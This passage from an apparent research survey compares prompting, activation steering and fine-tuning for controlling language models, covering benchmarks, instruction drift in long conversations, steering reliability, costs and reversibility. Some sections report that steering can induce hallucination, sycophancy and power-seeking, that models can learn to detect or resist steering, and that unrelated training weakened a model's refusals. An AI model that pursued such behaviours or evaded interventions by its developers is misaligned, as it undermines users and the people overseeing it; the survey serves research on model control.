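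Tuning the steering strength tends to favor steering over prompting. In AxBench, the researchers chose strengths on half of the test instructions and scored the methods on the other half, but they gave prompting only one attempt. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature, using cross-validation so that they never scored a strength on the answers used to choose it, and compared the result with a single prompt per concept. A fairer comparison would let a language model revise the prompt as many times as the experimenter adjusts the vector.

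In their tests of how much data each method needs, Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method and used it for every concept. They chose it using the same prompts as in the main evaluation, which they acknowledge may slightly inflate the methods' scores. Using the same strength for every concept can also hurt steering, because some concepts respond only within a narrow range of strengths.

The amount of training data affects the ranking too. Yang and colleagues cut the examples per concept from 144 to as few as 6 and measured how much of each method's improvement remained. Difference in means kept a relatively large share with few examples, though its improvement was small to begin with. HyperSteer, which uses a network trained on many concepts to compute a vector from a description, also kept a relatively large share. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the all-layer copy of prompting needed more data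 to approach their full effect. Prompting needs no examples, only a description that the model can interpret.

Fine-tuning's ranking is probably the least reliable. A hundred or so examples is very little for a method that can change every weight, and AxBench tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model. LoRA scored lower on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion one, possibly because its settings were poorly suited to the larger model. Bas and Novak describe fine-tuning as one of their three methods but report no results for it.

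The task itself also favors prompts, because chat models are trained so heavily to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the prompting baseline somewhat unfair for this reason. Their objection matters to anyone studying how models represent concepts internally, but much less to developers, who benefit from that training without having to do it themselves.

The judges also make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma toward ornithology and asked for the history of Walt Disney. The model described Disney as a "rather plain, mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the answer a concept rating of 0. The judge also gave 0 to an answer steered toward Spain that contained a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favored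 one method.

Errors like these would hurt steering more than prompting, because a steered model often expresses a concept indirectly while a prompted one tends to name it. Other errors could help steering. Bas and Novak warn that a judge may score caricatures of a trait highly and miss more realistic expressions of it.

### Larger models and behaviors that prompts handle badly

The largest model in these comparisons is Gemma-3-27B, on which Wu, Yu and colleagues tested RePS with 100 concepts. It is much larger than the models used in most steering research but still far smaller than the strongest current systems. AxBench's results suggest that prompting benefits more than other methods as models grow, although two sizes from one model family are weak evidence. RePS shows that better training can narrow the gap between prompting and other methods. It is reasonable to expect prompting to keep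 its lead at simple requests in the strongest models, but only a company with access to their weights could check.

Prompts have more trouble when someone is working against them. A developer may want a model never to mention a certain subject, even if users try to make it do so. An instruction to avoid the subject is just more text in the context, and a user can write text that argues with it or tells the model to ignore it. RePS can train a vector w for this purpose and remove the part of the activation that points along it:

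h′ = h − max(0, h·w) w / ‖w‖²

With w = (1, 0), the state (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), while (−3, 2) doesn't change because it doesn't point toward the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that RePS suppressed concepts about as well as the older training objective on the Gemma 2 models and better on the larger Gemma 3 models. It also withstood jailbreaks that defeated prompts. AxBench's main ranking doesn't reflect this advantage because it tests only whether a method can add a concept.

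Prompts can also fail when the requested behavior goes against the model's training. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, and its largest advantages also included sycophancy and power-seeking. A chat model has been trained to avoid making things up, so it may not follow an instruction to do so, but a steering vector changes the activations directly. This is useful to researchers who need a badly behaved model to test a safety monitor, and equally useful to an attacker who has the weights.

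However, most developers want less sycophancy, and a method that is good at producing a trait isn't necessarily good at removing it. A benchmark that tested how well methods reduce unwanted habits, with a carefully revised prompt, a well-chosen layer and enough fine-tuning data, might rank them differently than AxBench does.

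## How long, and over how wide a range of inputs, does each kind of control hold?

Most of the comparisons so far scored one reply to one request. In everyday use, an assistant has to maintain a behavior through a long conversation and on questions its developers never tried. The method that does best on the first reply may not do best on the tenth.

### Instructions in long conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One system prompt, for example, required every reply to be in French. To test whether the chatbot still followed that prompt, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a question about visiting London, and used a program to estimate the probability that the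 answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on, and gradually began to follow the other copy's.

Li and colleagues suspect that a system prompt loses its effect over a conversation because it gets a shrinking share of the model's attention. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 2.5% in a 4,000-token one. In the attention head they plotted, the share stayed nearly constant within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. This shows only that the model follows the prompt less as attention to it falls. But artificially raising that attention gave a better trade-off between stability and performance than repeating the prompt did, which is some evidence that the loss of attention is the cause.

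Newer models drift too. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models an instruction about style or format, such as avoiding pronouns, followed by 50 turns of ordinary questions. The share of replies that followed the instruction fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last, and by at most 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The average drop was 38% when models received three instructions together and 63% when they received three one at a time.

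When the user replaced an instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, so the age of the instruction seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had the first time, so length also does some harm.

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software discarded the oldest messages, which could include the instruction, and this may explain some of the drop. But accuracy also fell by 27% in a mixed test where the current instructions were never more than 15 turns old.

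Canaverde and colleagues put their instructions in the user's messages, but a developer would normally put them in the system prompt. *IHDec* (2026) reports a similar decline for system instructions, even with a method designed to give them priority. The decline was worst when the user's messages had contradicted the instruction twice.

Software that shortens old conversations needs to store standing instructions separately. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that gives the model only the relevant parts of the conversation history. Without a separate store for standing instructions, the system's score for following them fell from 8.18 to 1.95.

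### Prompting, steering and LoRA over ten turns

*DIAL* (2026) compares prompting, steering and a LoRA in the same ten-turn conversations. The task is AxBench's, with one concept per conversation. The steering method is a small trained network that reads a description of the concept and computes a push for every token. The LoRA learned from the same training signal, but it takes its cue from a line of text, at the start of the reply, that names the concept and the desired strength. These are the concept scores, out of 2:

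| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 10, with the concept restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | – |
| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| LoRA with a text cue | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| Prompt and steering | – | – | – | 1.62 |

An uncontrolled model scored 0.16 at turn 10, so by then the prompt and the LoRA had almost no effect. Steering lasted longest, as expected of a method that acts on every token.

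However, the comparison puts prompting and the LoRA at a disadvantage. The prompt came with the first request, and the model may have taken it to apply only to that request, which would explain why the score fell by more than half at the next turn. The LoRA depended on a cue that did not stay in place throughout, although its weights did. A LoRA trained to show one concept all the time would need no cue and might last at least as well as steering.

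Steering also weakened, even though a long conversation can't dilute the steering network's attention, which covers only the concept's description and the 16 most recent token positions. The network had been trained only on single replies. When the researchers put earlier, unrelated turns in front of half the training requests, the overall score (which also counts relevance and fluency) stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 without this training.

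### Steering on different questions and prompts

A fixed steering vector applies the same push at turn 50 as at turn 1, but it may not work on every question. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two chat models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They introduced steerability, the slope that later work on choosing layers adopted, and found that it was negative for almost half the questions in several sets. On those questions, the vector pushed the model the wrong way.

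Part of the variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better on one set when the desired answer was B and on another when it was A, even though the training examples contained equal numbers of each.

Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors under new system prompts and user messages that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Behaviors that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 on Llama 2 7B and 0.69 on Qwen 1.5 14B. The effect shrank on average, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

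*Where to Steer* repeats the tests with changed prompts. A steering vector applied at one fixed layer shifted behavior in the intended direction on 70 to 75% of questions for Llama and 69 to 78% for Qwen, compared with 75% and 83% under the original prompt. Most of the failures on Llama therefore also occurred under the original prompt. Steering was less reliable on free text, where a vector meant to make Llama's replies safer worked as intended on only 48% of prompts. Choosing a layer for each prompt raised this to 56%.

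Developers may be able to spot an unreliable vector before using it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated examples with the behavior from those without it. Bas and Novak found no link between separation and success across their 50 behaviors. They scored free text, while Braun used multiple-choice questions, so Braun's result may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

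Changing the answer labels can also make a steering vector fail. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes tests in which the task stayed the same but the prompt changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not change to match. The vector evidently promoted particular outputs without changing the model's understanding of the task.

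The same experiments added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at later ones, and found no evidence that the early addition quickly produced a self-sustaining state. But in Zhu and Zhu's tests, brief steering did affect the format of much later answers, perhaps through the words already written. They call for tests on longer text and on tasks that need control at several stages.

### Models that correct for steering

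McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, with a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

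While being steered, the 70-billion-parameter model restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters did so in under 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. The test included only one large model, so the difference could be due to size, architecture or training.

The model's corrections seem to be triggered mainly by the off-topic text in its own reply. When it continued from an off-topic opening with steering turned off, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. A vector that makes an assistant slightly less flattering produces no such obvious mistake, so it would probably trigger fewer corrections. Prompts can strengthen the resistance to steering. An instruction to get back on track after drifting off topic raised the share of replies with a restart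 from 7.4% to 31.7%.

Models can also learn to detect steering vectors. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) asked seven models whether someone had injected a concept into their activations. Before training, the models reported at most 8% of injections. After LoRA training, the best model reported 95.5% of them, with no false alarms on unmodified inputs.

Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals, partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the answer the vector promoted.

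### Fine-tuned behavior on new inputs and after more training

Fine-tuning can generalize too little or too much, as the earlier experiments on sycophancy and insecure code showed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's detection training used 500 concepts and generalized to 121 new ones. It also worked on vectors from other methods if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. When they didn't, detection fell to between 0 and 9%, even though the vectors were just as long.

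The same experiment gives some indirect evidence on how well trained behavior survives further training. Qwen 2.5 32B had learned to refuse harmful requests and complied with only 1% of them. After the detection training, it complied with 23% without any steering, even though half the training data was ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's existing abilities. Behavior trained into the weights can therefore weaken during later training, even when that training is about something else.

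That evidence comes from one model and one kind of training, and refusal may be unusually fragile. To find out how long reduced sycophancy lasts, for example, one would have to train a model to be less sycophantic, continue training it on unrelated data, and repeat the sycophancy test at intervals.

A developer who moves to a new model can copy a prompt across and test it again, but has to compute a new steering vector, because the old one describes a direction in the old model's activations. A fine-tuned behavior requires another training run.

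### What each method costs to run

A prompt adds tokens to every call. Repeating a 100-token instruction in each of 50 turns adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation. These tokens take up space in the context window and increase the attention computation for each new token.

A fixed vector requires only one addition per token at each steered layer, while more elaborate steering takes more compute. On Gemma-2-9B in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, the model ran at 96 to 99% of its normal output rate with the network in *DIAL*, and at 84 to 86% with FLAS, which computes each edit in several steps. With DIAL's network, the first token took up to 1.45 times as long to appear, because the network also edits every position in the prompt.

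These networks also need training, so steering doesn't always avoid it. Training took 4 hours on one high-end GPU for the version that handles concepts, 12 hours for the version that stays effective over ten turns, and about 100 hours for one that also handles personas and formatting rules.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, requires extra computation only once, during training, and the model then runs at its normal speed with no extra tokens. Full fine-tuning produces a second complete set of weights to store and serve, while a LoRA adapter takes up far less space.

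### Reading and undoing a change

Anyone can read a prompt, but that doesn't tell them how closely the model will follow it. A steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and its label may be misleading, as the effect of answer letters shows. Steering leaves no instruction in the conversation, so developers have to record the vector and its strength separately if they want to trace a strange reply later. Weight changes are the hardest to interpret. Comparing two sets of weights shows which numbers differ but doesn't reveal how the model's behavior will change, and even searching OLMo 3's training data for the cause explained little of its added sycophancy.

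A developer can delete a prompt or set the steering coefficient α to zero at any time, but the model's earlier replies stay in the context and may keep the behavior going. Starting a new conversation removes that influence.

To undo fine-tuning, the developer needs the original weights or a separate copy of the change. Scaling down a LoRA undoes only part of the change. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did this with Gemma 2 9B, whose detection training had badly damaged its scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

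| Share of the weight change kept | Injections detected | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 70% | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0% | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |

Removing a tenth of the change did not reduce detection and recovered 20 points in mathematics. Subtracting the LoRA becomes less dependable once the developer has trained the model further with the LoRA merged into its weights, because the later changes remain and were learned with the LoRA in place.
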